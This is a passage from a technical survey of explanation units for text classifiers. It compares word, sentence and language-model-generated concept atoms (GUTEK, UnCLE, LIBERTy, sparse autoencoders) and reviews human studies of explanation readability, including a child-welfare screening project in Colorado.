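Single words can also be too small a unit. *Double Trouble* (2021) includes the film-review sentence "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age". Its classifier still labelled the sentence positive with certainty whichever single word was removed. Deleting one word at a time therefore makes every word look unimportant, even though the sentence as a whole clearly matters.

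*On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) proposes whole sentences as atoms, mainly because deleting words produces texts unlike those the classifier was trained on. Its example is a hypothetical classifier that judges every natural text correctly but reverses its answer when there is no verb. Deleting "was" from "The food was nice" then changes the prediction, and an explanation based on that change describes an error that would never occur on natural text. Removing a whole sentence leaves the grammar of the others intact.

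To measure the difference, they took 10,000 passages from Wikipedia and made two copies of each, removing a random sentence from one and the same number of random words from the other. They embedded every text with BERT and calculated the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the altered embeddings would have to move to match the originals. This distance was 8.6 for missing words and 4.1 for missing sentences.

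In a second experiment, a random forest tried to tell altered texts from originals using only their embeddings. Guessing would be right half the time. These are its accuracies on Wikipedia passages for four language models:

| Language model | Five words missing | One sentence missing |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| DistilBERT | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| RoBERTa | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| ELECTRA | 0.92 | 0.60 |

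Results on Amazon reviews, newspaper articles and Reddit comments were similar, though RoBERTa's figure for missing sentences rose to 0.76. The passages averaged 137.7 words in 5.1 sentences, so removing a sentence took out about 27 words on average. The forest still detected this less reliably than the loss of five scattered words. This is good evidence that deleting sentences keeps texts closer to normal, but it doesn't show how often a classifier mispredicts on the texts with missing words, which is what matters for an explanation.

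### Fewer patterns, coarser answers

Larger atoms also leave fewer combinations to test. A 200-word review in ten sentences has 2^200 (about 1.6 × 10^60) deletion patterns by word, but only 2^10 = 1,024 by sentence. A program could try all 1,024 with far fewer than the 5,000 samples LIME usually uses. The gap is smaller for a linear surrogate, which only needs enough samples to estimate 200 weights instead of ten. It matters more when words interact, or when the classifier is too slow to call more than a few times.

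Rychener and colleagues built GUTEK, a method that splits a text into sentences and generates the perturbed versions with the fewest sentences missing. It then fits an ordinary linear regression, whose weights are the explanation. They tested GUTEK on classifiers that decide whether a passage answers a question, and treated the sentence containing the answer as the correct explanation. For LIME, they added up the word weights in each sentence. The score, out of 100, measures the overlap between the chosen sentence and the correct one.

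| Method | Samples | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | none | 24.6 | 25.4 |
| LIME | 10 | 37.7 | 38.5 |
| LIME | 100 | 58.0 | 69.9 |
| GUTEK | 10 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| GUTEK | 100 | 91.4 | 90.5 |

The comparison favours GUTEK. Ten samples are far too few to estimate weights for well over 100 words, and even 100 samples is a fiftieth of LIME's default. Rychener and colleagues report that LIME still scored lower with 1,000 samples on a random subset of the passages. More importantly, the correct answer is always a sentence, so the test cannot reward a method for finding the right word within it. Rychener and colleagues also created the benchmark, which assumes that the classifier relies on the sentence containing the answer, and this may not always be true.

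A sentence atom cannot show which of its words mattered. In one negative film review, LIME picked out "worst", while GUTEK returned the whole sentence, which shows that "worst" described the villain and not the screenplay. But if the classifier responds to "worst" in any context, LIME's explanation describes the classifier's behaviour better, and the sentence wrongly suggests that the classifier takes account of what the word describes. Rychener and colleagues point out that finding the important sentences first and then testing the words inside them reduces the search but brings back the unnatural texts.

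They recommend choosing the unit to suit the text. Words may work better for tweets, and paragraphs for long documents whose sentences depend on one another. The form of the explanation can stay the same when the unit changes. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) looks for a set of words that keeps a network's prediction the same however the other words vary within given limits, and the method also works with characters or sentences.

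Phrases lie between words and sentences. The simplest are n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. A 200-word review has 199 two-word runs, so the vocabulary stays small, and "not good" can be a single atom. ReX's order atom with a distance of exactly 1 expresses the same condition. An order atom with a distance of at most 2 would also include "not very good", which a two-word run misses. Neighbouring runs overlap, so a program cannot always switch off one atom without affecting another. For example, deleting "not" from "is not good" removes both "is not" and "not good". Dividing the text into separate phrases avoids the overlap, but then a program has to decide where each phrase begins and ends, a problem that Rychener and colleagues leave open.

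Larger units also make an explanation harder to apply to other texts. Many reviews contain "worst", but hardly any repeat a whole sentence from another review, so a rule built from sentence atoms would cover little beyond the text it explains. A condition such as "the review criticises the villain" could apply to many reviews, but someone has to judge whether it is true.

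## Concepts written by language models as atoms

A concept atom is a condition in ordinary language that a person or a model has to judge, such as "the review praises the acting". The same condition can be true of many reviews with different wording. A rule made of concept atoms can therefore describe a classifier that responds to a review's meaning, regardless of its wording.

A program has to propose each atom, decide whether it holds for a given text, and change the text so that it no longer holds. For the word "superb", the program copies the word from the text, searches for it and deletes it. For a concept, a large language model usually performs each of these steps.

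### UnCLE: rewriting instead of deleting

Liu and colleagues built UnCLE, a framework that puts concept atoms into LIME, Anchors, LORE and Kernel SHAP (a version of SHAP that fits a linear model to perturbations). Each method still fits its weights, rules or trees in its own way, and only the vocabulary and the perturbations change. For text, the procedure is:

1. GPT-4o reads the text and proposes concepts that matter for the task. In one example it takes the viewpoint of a professional film reviewer and returns four.
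2. The explanation method draws vectors of 0s and 1s, with one entry per concept.
3. A second language model, DeepSeek-V3, writes a text for each vector. The text must satisfy every concept marked 1 and no concept marked 0.
4. The classifier labels these texts, and the method fits its explanation to the vectors and the labels.

The program never checks whether a new text satisfies a concept. It assumes that the rewriting model followed its instructions, so a failed rewrite enters the data with the wrong value (0 or 1) for that concept.

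Four concepts can be present or absent in only 16 combinations, compared with more than a million for 20 words. With the 1,000 samples that Liu and colleagues used for LIME, each combination would come up about 60 times on average. But a vector of concepts no longer determines the text. Two reviews may both praise the acting, one calling it "competent" and the other "breathtaking", and the classifier may treat them differently. The same problem arose with income ranges in tables.

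### How accurate are the rewrites?

The test of the rewriting step used 250 sentences from each of four data sets, with ten rewrites per sentence. In two of the data sets, the concepts were types of names, such as people, places and organisations, which human annotators had marked. A BERT model trained to recognise names checked the results. For film reviews and news stories, GPT-4o both proposed the concepts and checked the rewrites. These are the percentages of rewrites that met the request, for DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of another language model, Qwen2.5:

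| Rewriting model | Names, CoNLL | Names, OntoNotes | Film reviews | News stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.5 | 98.1 | 97.7 | 94.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 98.1 | 97.3 | 97.5 | 95.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 92.4 | 91.9 | 92.3 | 91.3 |

The figures for names are more convincing because annotators defined those concepts. The 97.7% figure for film reviews measures only how often GPT-4o accepted DeepSeek-V3's interpretation of concepts such as "believable characters".

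None of the figures measure whether the rest of the text stayed the same. A rewrite that removes the praise for the acting, but also changes the film, the tone and the length, counts as a success if the requested concepts are right. The published instructions make such changes likely. They specify one sentence of 5 to 20 words that resembles a given sentence, but the template has slots only for the data set and the concepts, not for that sentence. If the experiments used the template as printed, DeepSeek-V3 never received the text it was supposed to alter. The "perturbations" of a review would then be new sentences about the same concepts, which are a weak basis for explaining how that review was classified.

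### From 3.9% to 24.5% coverage

With concept atoms, the coverage of Anchors rules for a BERT classifier of film reviews rose from 3.9% to 24.5%. In the other three text comparisons, which include news stories and DeepSeek-V3 as the classifier, coverage rose from 3.4–4.7% to 22.8–24.2%.

Some of this rise may occur simply because the concept rules have fewer atoms. If each atom is on in half of the perturbations, independently of the others, coverage depends only on the number of atoms, as with the four-word rule for the restaurant review. Two concepts give 25% and five words give about 3%, which is close to the published figures. Under the same assumption, a vocabulary of four concepts cannot produce a rule with less than 6.25% coverage, so concept rules would exceed 3.9% even if the concepts had nothing to do with the classifier.

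Liu and colleagues state, however, that they compared the two versions on word-level perturbations, which mask words in the text. Concepts have a different advantage there, because a text can express the same concept in several places. Suppose a review praises the acting in three places, and each survives the masking half the time. At least one survives in seven texts out of eight, while a word that appears only once survives in four out of eight. Liu and colleagues don't explain how they decided whether a text with gaps still satisfied a concept.

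Either way, the 24.5% does not measure the share of real film reviews to which the rule applies, which would require a judge to go through a collection of reviews. The change in precision is better evidence for UnCLE. Anchors gained an average of 13.0 points of precision across all text and image tasks, so the rules did not become less reliable as they became broader.

### Masking half the words or half the concepts

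To test the weights from LIME and Kernel SHAP, Liu and colleagues masked the most important atoms and measured how far the classifier's probability for its original answer fell. They averaged the fall over all shares from 1% to 100% of the atoms:

AOPC = (AOPC₁ + AOPC₂ + … + AOPC₁₀₀)/100

where AOPCₖ is the average fall after masking the top k% of the atoms. A larger fall is supposed to mean a better explanation. Concept atoms raised the score by 0.164 for LIME and 0.151 for Kernel SHAP, again averaged over text and images.

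Masking the same share of atoms can remove different amounts of text. The sentence "The acting is superb, the leads have real chemistry and even the extras convince, but the plot drags" has 18 words and two concepts, praise for the acting and criticism of the plot. Masking half of the words removes nine, while masking half of the concepts removes the first 14 words, or 78% of the sentence, if the acting is masked first. Masking the plot first would remove far fewer than nine, so concepts don't always have the advantage. But the test masks the most important concept first, and reviewers tend to write more about what matters most to them. If masking a concept means writing a new sentence, as in UnCLE's own perturbations, all 18 words may change.

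The higher score could therefore reflect bigger changes to the text as well as better explanations. Counting the altered words would help to separate the two, as would measuring how far the probability falls when concepts are masked at random. The paper reports neither for text. The problem is smaller when comparing two concept methods. For BERT on film reviews, Kernel SHAP with UnCLE scored 0.577 and an earlier concept method, the Text Bottleneck Model, scored 0.510.

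### The study with 18 people

In the paper's user study, eighteen graduate students with machine learning experience saw an image, the classifier's label and an explanation, then predicted whether the label would stay the same for each of five altered images. Some explanations were UnCLE's rules, which highlighted an object and stated that the label would hold as long as that object remained. The others came from an existing method, EAC, which gave each object a weight. When students predicted that the label would stay, they were right 72.0% of the time with rules and 63.9% with weights. In a second task, they predicted when the label would change and were right 97.0% of the time with UnCLE's counterfactuals and 82.8% with weights.

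Both kinds of explanation used objects as atoms, so the study compared rules and counterfactuals with weights and provides no evidence that concepts are easier to use than words. A highlighted object in a picture is also easier to recognise than an "engrossing plot" in a review. The researchers kept only students who would follow a deliberately counter-intuitive explanation, so that nobody relied on their own feelings. But concept atoms in text require readers to judge for themselves whether, for example, a plot is engrossing.

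### Yes-or-no questions

A program can avoid rewriting by asking a language model about each existing text. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about a study that found exercise to be healthy. It encodes the answer to "Is it about health?" as 1 and the answer to "Is it about politics?" as 0.

*Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Text Bottleneck Model, a classifier built on concepts that a language model proposes. The language model assigns each text a value for each concept, such as positive, negative or absent, and a linear layer predicts the class from a weighted sum of these values. According to *ClinStructor* (2025), the list of concepts grows in rounds. Each round trains the classifier on the whole data set, and the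 language model then looks for new concepts in the examples with the largest errors.

The final step of this classifier needs no surrogate, because anyone can check the sum. If "acting" is positive with a weight of 0.8 and "plot" is negative with a weight of 1.5, the total is −0.7 and the review is classified as negative. However, how the language model arrived at "positive" for the acting remains hidden. Ludan and colleagues tested the approach on 12 data sets. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) points out that each text takes several queries to GPT-4, which limited the experiments to about 250 texts per data set. Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) have since proposed a version that uses a small language model and needs no annotations from a large one.

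A bottleneck model can also imitate another classifier. In Liu and colleagues' tests on film reviews, the bottleneck model agreed with BERT on 82.4% of texts, compared with 86.3% for Kernel SHAP with UnCLE and 92.6% for UnCLE's weights, rules and counterfactuals together. The test texts were concept-level perturbations, which probably favoured UnCLE because its explanations had been fitted to such texts.

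*Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) presents QA-Emb, a method that uses a list of answers to questions about a text as the text's embedding. The paper uses these embeddings to predict brain activity, measured by fMRI, in three people who listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories. GPT-4 generated 674 questions, including "Does the sentence describe a physical action?". Two smaller language models answered them for each run of ten words in the stories, and a ridge regression predicted the brain activity from the answers.

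The correlation between predicted and measured brain activity averaged 0.116. This is low in absolute terms, but 26% higher than for an established interpretable method whose 985 features record how words occur together. It was also 5% higher than for BERT's embeddings, but 7% lower than for the best embeddings from Llama models. For one listener, a selection of 29 questions reached 0.122, compared with 0.118 for all 985 features. Concept atoms can therefore make a model much shorter without making it less accurate, although this result may not carry over from predicting brain activity to explaining a text classifier.

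Answering hundreds of questions about every text takes a lot of computation, so Benara and colleagues trained one small network to give all 674 answers at once. Its answers matched the larger model's 88.5% of the time, and the average correlation fell only from 0.114 to 0.111. They explain that each prediction draws on many questions and many runs of words, so single errors matter little. Errors matter more when the answers are the explanation. With 88.5% agreement, about three of 29 statements about a text would differ from the larger model's, and both parts of a two-atom rule would match only 78% of the time if the errors were independent.

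Methods that use only existing texts also have trouble with concepts that occur together. Suppose a classifier responds only to praise for the script. Reviewers praise the script in 80% of the reviews that praise the acting and in 20% of the others. If "praises the acting" is in the vocabulary and "praises the script" is not, a linear surrogate gives the acting a weight of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Removing only the praise for the acting from each review would correctly give a weight of 0, so the rewriting step is useful if a model can do this without changing anything else.

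### Features that get their names afterwards

Methods that ask GPT-4 for concepts are limited to the ones it proposes. HypotheSAEs, introduced by Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, first looks for patterns in the texts and then describes them in words. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct each text's embedding from a few active features out of a large set. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable theme.

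The method has three steps, which *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes in detail:

1. The autoencoder turns every text into a list of feature activations, most of them zero.
2. A statistical model, such as a linear regression with an L1 penalty, selects the features that best predict a target.
3. A language model compares texts that activate a selected feature strongly with texts that don't activate it at all, and describes the difference.

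When the target was clicks on headlines, one description was "mentions being surprised or shocked". To explain a classifier, the target would be the classifier's outputs, for the same reason that thresholds should be learned from those outputs rather than from the true outcomes.

On artificial data with known answers, Movva and colleagues' method recovered the right concepts better than the methods they compared it with, by at least 0.06 in F1. On real data, they report about twice as many statistically significant findings, with a tenth to a hundredth of the computation that recent methods based on language models need. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that autoencoders are most useful for finding unknown concepts, a task to which other techniques are less suited. Those techniques may be better for acting on a concept that one already has in mind.

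A feature and its name are different atoms. A program can compute whether the feature is active, but a person has to read the name, which is only a summary of some examples. Suppose the feature is active in 100 of 1,000 headlines, the name fits 150, and 80 headlines are in both groups. A reader who relies on the name will apply the explanation to 70 headlines where the feature is inactive and miss 20 where it is active. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, report that language models often write descriptions that are too broad, and that the wording depends heavily on the prompt and the model. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) notes that autoencoders trained from different random starting points often learn different sets of features, so two runs might explain the same classifier with different concepts.

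### Who decides whether the plot is exciting?

Whether a review has an exciting plot depends on who judges it, unlike whether it contains the word "superb". For most concept atoms, a language model makes this judgment, so the precision of a concept rule depends on that model and on the exact wording of its instructions. A reader who judges differently is applying a different rule from the one the program tested.

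UnCLE's instructions to the rewriting model, for example, include a sample sentence about a film whose viewer liked "the real issues tucked between the silly and crude storyline". The sample counts as having an exciting or engrossing plot, on the grounds that real issues imply real conflicts. Many readers would say that a "silly and crude" storyline is the opposite. A rule that begins "if the plot is exciting" would mislead them, however precise it was on the rewritten texts.

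Checking descriptions with a second language model helps only in part. In a common test, a model uses a feature's description to predict where the feature will be active. Feldhus and Kopf object that a high score may reflect the predicting model's skill at spotting patterns rather than the quality of the description. In the study that introduced this test, only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons in a language model had descriptions that scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

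The objection is weaker for concrete concepts, such as a nurse's department, a patient's headache or the presence of a person's name, which leave little room for opinion. For the benchmark in *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o was asked to write texts containing such details, and thirteen annotators checked for them. They found the requested details, stated or implied, 100% of the time in descriptions of illness and 97.9% of the time in interviews with nurses, and they agreed closely with one another. In personal statements for job applications, the figure was 84.7%. Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o leaves out socially sensitive details such as race. If so, explanations that depend on these details would be the hardest to check, even though checking them matters most.

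Defining concepts more narrowly also keeps atoms checkable. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) introduces ConceptX, which identifies the parts of a prompt that shaped a language model's answer. Its "concepts" are content words that have many links in ConceptNet, a large public network of word meanings. They are word-presence atoms that exclude words like "the" and "of", so a reader can find each one in the prompt. ConceptX can delete a word or replace it with a neutral word or its opposite. On three language models, its explanations were at least as faithful as those of TokenSHAP, which scores every token. But ConceptX cannot express "praises the acting" if the writer never uses those words. Replacing "good" with "bad" also measures a larger change than removing "good", as happened when a language model filled LIME's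 gaps.

### Scores against known effects

A rewrite can also change more than the concept, or change the concept too little. Measuring how much this matters requires knowing the concept's true effect on the classifier. In LIBERTy, Toker and colleagues create texts for which they can calculate this effect. They first write equations that determine the facts about an invented person. In the data on violence against nurses, for example, gender and race influence the department, and all the facts together influence the risk. GPT-4o then writes an interview from these facts, a short personal background and a template.

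To change one concept, the program gives it a new value, recalculates everything that depends on it, and has GPT-4o write the interview again with the same background and template. GPT-4o always picks its most likely next word, which removes random variation. The effect on the classifier f is then

effect = f(new text) − f(original text)

In one pair, changing the nurse's gender from male to female also changed the department from psychiatry to intensive care, because the equations link the two. The texts also differ in small ways. For example, only the first gives the nurse a name, James.

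The benchmark covers three kinds of text, averaging more than 300 words each: the interviews, posts about symptoms and personal statements for jobs. Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five classifiers. One method has another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, edit the original text to change the concept. Matching methods use existing texts instead of edited ones. To estimate how gender affects a male nurse's result, they find the three most similar interviews with female nurses and compare the classifier's outputs. The table shows averages for some of the methods. An error of 0 is perfect. The order score is the share of cases in which the explanation correctly identifies which of two changes raises a class's probability more, so guessing would give about 0.5.

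| Method | Error | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites by Gemini | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Matching by general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching by predicted concept values | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching by a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Erasing the concept inside the classifier (symptom posts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The rewrites ranked concepts no better than guessing. On CEBaB, an earlier benchmark of short restaurant reviews, rewrites by language models had beaten matching. People had written that benchmark's reference texts by making small edits to the original reviews. Toker and colleagues argue that language models did well there because they edit much as people do, which doesn't show that the models capture a concept's effect.

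The result is a serious concern for any method that relies on rewriting, but it does not test UnCLE directly, since UnCLE was not among the eight. The two also differ in what they measure. UnCLE tries to vary each concept separately, while LIBERTy's effects include everything that follows from a change, such as a new department. Gemini did not have the equations, so it had to guess these consequences, and some of its error comes from wrong guesses. An applicant who wants to know whether gender alone made a difference may not want these consequences included at all.

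The choice of instructions may have slightly worsened Gemini's scores. Toker and colleagues compared four versions on the job statements and used the one that holds a concept's causes fixed but lets its consequences change, which they call the best. But in their results, the version that holds all other concepts fixed had lower error (0.54 against 0.57) and a better order score (0.58 against 0.54). The difference is too small to change the ranking, since the best matching method had an error of 0.35 and an order score of 0.72 on those texts.

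The averages also overstate that method's lead. It measures similarity with a DeBERTa model trained on the task, and its error was only 0.16 when the classifier was also a DeBERTa model. When the classifier was GPT-4o, the method's error was 0.48, compared with 0.58 for Gemini's rewrites. Matching needs no rewriting, but a person or program still has to decide which texts in the pool have the concept.

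Toker and colleagues acknowledge that the texts are synthetic and the equations simplified. They argue that an explanation should be faithful to the classifier, so the equations need not match the world. This argument works for the classifier's outputs, which are real for any pair of texts. But the equations determine which pairs are compared. If they gave gender no influence on department, the same classifier would get a different "true" effect for gender.

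The errors also affect what an auditor would learn. When GPT-4o judged the job statements, work experience, education and race had the largest true effects. Estimates from Gemini's rewrites had socioeconomic status in the top three instead of race, and those from the best matching method had age instead of race.

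## What people can read: experiments and a child-welfare office

The case for richer atoms, such as "the review praises the acting", depends on the assumption that people find them easier to use than lists of words or thresholds. Most of the evidence so far concerns coverage, fidelity or running time, none of which involves a reader. Readability is how quickly and correctly a person can understand an atom and apply it to a new input, so measuring it requires experiments with people.

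### Liking, speed and prediction

Researchers measure readability in three main ways. They ask people how much they like an explanation or how easy it seems, they time people's answers, or they check whether people can predict what the classifier will do. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) calls the prediction task forward simulation. A person sees an input, possibly with an explanation, and estimates the classifier's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person changes an attribute to get a different output.

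A wrong prediction can have two causes. The reader may misapply the explanation, or may apply it correctly when the explanation itself is wrong about the classifier. Suppose that there are two classes, that a reader applies an explanation correctly to a share r of inputs, and that the explanation agrees with the classifier on a share q. If the two kinds of error are independent, the share of correct predictions is

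r × q + (1 − r) × (1 − q)

The second term covers the cases where two errors cancel out. If an explanation's fidelity is 80% and a reader applies it correctly 95% of the time, the reader predicts the classifier correctly in 77% of cases. Swapping the two figures also gives 77%. Researchers therefore can't tell from a low score whether an explanation was hard to read or wrong, unless they also compare people's answers with the explanation's predictions.

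### Rules about aliens

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* by writing the rules themselves and presenting them as the reasoning of a machine learning system. There was no separate classifier, so the rules could not misrepresent one.

The rules described aliens, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. In half of the experiments, the rules listed the foods an alien likes in various settings, and in the other half, treatments for its symptoms. A rule might have conditions such as "rainy" and "grumpy" and the result "dairy or vegetables". An on-screen glossary showed, for example, that bagels, rice and pasta are grains.

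Participants had three tasks. In the simulation task, they used the rules to choose a suitable food or medicine. In the verification task, they were given a recommendation and checked whether it followed from the rules. In the counterfactual task, they decided whether changing one observation about the alien would make a correct recommendation incorrect, or the reverse.

Each experiment varied one kind of complexity:

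- **Length:** the explanation had 2, 5 or 10 rules, with 2 or 5 terms in each rule's output.
- **New concepts:** the rules used 1, 3 or 5 intermediate concepts, which were combinations of simpler conditions. The rules either wrote out each combination in full or referred to it by a name defined at the top.
- **Repetition:** the conditions that applied to the alien appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times in the rules.

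Lage and colleagues ran each experiment once with food and once with medicine, recruiting 150 people each time on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They told participants to put accuracy first and speed second. After excluding people who failed the practice questions and a few who took very long breaks, they kept 367 of the original 900 participants. Because people who failed the practice questions were excluded, the results may understate the difficulty for a typical reader.

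The table shows the estimated effect of each change, and the ranges cover the food and medicine versions. Participants rated difficulty from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard), and the times are for correct answers only.

| Change to the explanation | Extra seconds | Extra difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.0–1.2 | 0.05 |
| One more output term per rule | 1.6–2.4 | 0.12 |
| One more intermediate concept | 5.9–6.0 | 0.18–0.25 |
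| Concepts named instead of written out | 7.9–13.0 | 0.12–0.23 |
| One more repetition | 0.9–1.9 | 0.06–0.07 |

New concepts had a statistically significant effect on time in both versions, length in only one, and repetition in neither. A peer-reviewed account of the experiments, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), ranks new concepts as the most burdensome kind of complexity, followed by length and then repetition.

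None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think their instructions led people to take longer over hard questions instead of getting them wrong. The odds of a correct answer were about 20% to 28% higher when concepts had names, which would partly make up for the extra time, but this difference could be due to chance.

The task mattered more than most of the changes to the rules. Counterfactual questions took between 9 and 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and people answered fewer of them correctly. So a reader who can apply a rule to a loan applicant may still struggle to work out what would happen if the applicant's income rose.

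Difficulty ratings mostly rose with response times. This may be partly because Mechanical Turk workers earn more per hour when they finish a task sooner, which gives them a reason to prefer quick questions.

### When a richer atom saves effort

Suppose several rules about loans contain the condition "has no job or earns less than 15,000". A designer could define this once as "financially insecure" and use that name in the rules. Each rule would be shorter, with one atom in place of two. Lage and colleagues found that names like this slowed people down by 8 to 13 seconds, although they had expected the names to save time. Perhaps this is because a reader has to find and combine the definition and the rule instead of reading one long line.

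An explanation with fewer atoms is therefore not necessarily easier to use. LIME's complexity penalty would count "financially insecure" as one item even if the reader had to look it up. In these experiments, one more concept added about as much time as five or six more rules. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments, and participants had to work through every concept to answer a question.

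Participants in the experiments also had little chance to benefit from the names. Each named concept appeared only twice in a set of rules, and the researchers shuffled the terms between questions to prevent people from memorising them. In practice, a reader may use the same atom many times. If a definition takes ten seconds to learn and saves two seconds per use, it saves time overall after more than five uses. Such a definition might help a loan adviser who sees the term every day, but not an applicant who receives one letter.

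Familiar concepts such as "adult" should need little or no learning. Lage and colleagues cite an earlier study by Schmid and colleagues, in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes helped people work through a program faster, and suggest testing whether familiarity changes their own result. People can still disagree about whether a familiar concept atom is true. These experiments avoided that difficulty by giving every concept an exact definition.

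### Ten properties of a feature

In tables, many of the problems with atoms come from the columns they use. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, drew this lesson from five projects in child-welfare screening, online courses, cybersecurity, heart surgery and satellite monitoring. The people using the predictions were experts in their own fields but not in machine learning. In every project, confusion about the features was a major obstacle to using the model.

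They found that researchers often call a feature "interpretable" simply because a person chose it or because its name uses ordinary words. Their taxonomy distinguishes ten properties. Most of the examples below come from their projects or from an imaginary model that predicts a car's top speed.

| Property | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | It correlates with the outcome | Horsepower, for top speed |
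| Model-compatible | The model can process it without an error | "Colour is blue" stored as true or false, for a model that can't take colour names |
| Model-ready | It is in the final form used in training | Horsepower rescaled to a standard range |
| Readable | It contains no unfamiliar codes | "Mother is missing date of birth", not "M_miss_DOB" |
| Human-worded | It uses the reader's natural phrasing | "The child has no siblings", not "the child has siblings: false" |
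| Understandable | It refers to a quantity people can reason about | Age, but not the logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | People can see why it would affect the outcome | Horsepower for top speed, but not a parent's missing birth date for a child's risk |
| Abstract concept | It combines measurements into an idea that users know | "Participation", from hours of video watched and homework attempts |
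| Trackable | People can trace it to the original data | Average heart rate shown with the full recording |
| Simulatable | People can recalculate it themselves | "Total miles travelled per year" |

A feature has to be readable to be human-worded, and trackable to be simulatable. "Yearly miles travelled" is trackable but not simulatable, because nobody can recalculate it without knowing whether it means a total, an average or a trend.

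A feature can also be readable without being meaningful. Readers can understand that a parent's birth date is missing, but few would expect this to lower a child's risk. An explanation that lists this condition may be faithful to the model and still confuse the reader.

### Undoing the preparation

Software often converts features into forms that help a model learn but are harder for people to read. Zytek and colleagues illustrate this with data on patches of forest. Standardisation, which subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, turns an elevation of 3,179 metres into 0.784. One-hot encoding replaces the name of a wilderness area with four true-or-false columns. Other common steps fill in missing values or merge several columns into new ones with no everyday meaning.

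An explanation can reverse some of these steps, or add new ones for the reader's benefit:

| Transform | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the scaling | Standardised elevation of 0.784 | 3,179 metres |
| Reverse other calculations | Square root of a value | The value |
| Restore a category | Four true-or-false columns for wilderness areas | "Wilderness area: Comanche Peak" |
| Use meaningful bins | "2,525 to 3,192 metres" | "Subalpine" |
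| Combine measurements | 450 metres across and 56 metres vertically to water | 453 metres to water |
| Use a broader category | Individual soil type | One of eight geological zones |
| Build an abstract concept | Light at 9 am, noon and 3 pm | "Light level: high" |
| Mark filled-in values | An elevation with no note | An elevation marked as measured or estimated |
| Link to the original data | Average pulse | The full pulse recording |

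Some of these changes leave fidelity unchanged. The figures in the forest example imply an average elevation of about 2,960 metres and a standard deviation of 280. Since 2,960 + 0.5 × 280 = 3,100, the atoms "standardised elevation is above 0.5" and "elevation is above 3,100 metres" hold for exactly the same patches of forest, but only the version in metres makes sense to a forester.

Meaningful bins are different because they can change which inputs satisfy an atom. In the forest data, elevations of 3,123 and 3,179 metres are both subalpine. If a classifier changed its prediction at 3,150 metres, an explanation using only the word "subalpine" would not show that change. Replacing a learned body-mass threshold of 27.4 with the more familiar 30 involves the same trade-off.

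Zytek and colleagues also warn that someone could use abstract concepts to hide what a model does. For instance, a developer could put race into a broad category called "socioeconomic factors". If race added 0.3 to a person's risk score and income subtracted 0.3, an explanation that combined them would show no effect.

The taxonomy draws on project experience rather than experiments on each property, and such experiments are rare. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that mentioned interpretable features. Only 30 defined the term or described how to measure it, and one measured interpretability directly with a user study. In that study, 35 people received a feature's definition and formula and tried to calculate its value for new data.

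### The screeners in Colorado

The most detailed of the five projects took place in a Colorado county where social workers screen reports of possible child abuse. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with 19 screeners and supervisors for a year. A team usually took five to ten minutes to decide whether to investigate a case, weighing facts that raised the child's risk against facts that lowered it.

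The county was introducing a model that gave each child a risk score from 1 to 20. The score reflected the likelihood that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The model was a linear regression trained on 461 features, with a penalty that set many of the weights to zero. Researchers often consider such simple models interpretable without further explanation.

Zytek and colleagues first watched the screeners work without the model. They then asked three teams to each review seven to nine past cases with the scores available. The screeners often ignored a score that contradicted their own judgment. They were unsure what the score meant and worried that it could discourage critical thinking.

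The researchers designed five kinds of explanation and discussed them with the screeners. One showed similar past cases, but the screeners thought it might bias decisions, so the researchers left it out of the later tests. Twelve data or social scientists and 13 of the screeners tested the other four. Each person read seven case descriptions with synthetic data. After each one, they decided whether to investigate and said which explanations had helped. The table gives the percentage of case reviews in which people found each explanation helpful.

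| Explanation | Screeners | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of each feature to this child's score | 91.8 | 90.7 |
| Tool for changing features and seeing the new score | 16.4 | 22.6 |
| Feature values in past cases with a given score | 20.5 | 8.0 |
| Overall importance of each feature | 0 | 0 |

The explanation that listed features with SHAP weights was the clear favourite. Still, the screeners reported using the model's prediction "a lot" or "a great deal" in only 15.6% of cases, compared with 46.4% for the non-experts.

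Much of the confusion about the list came from its conditions. The original version showed statements such as "child has siblings" with the value "False". One participant found this hard to interpret and asked for positive statements such as "no perpetrator named". Zytek and colleagues therefore rewrote every false condition as a true sentence, such as "child does not have siblings". In effect, they replaced a false presence atom with a true absence atom, without changing the model.

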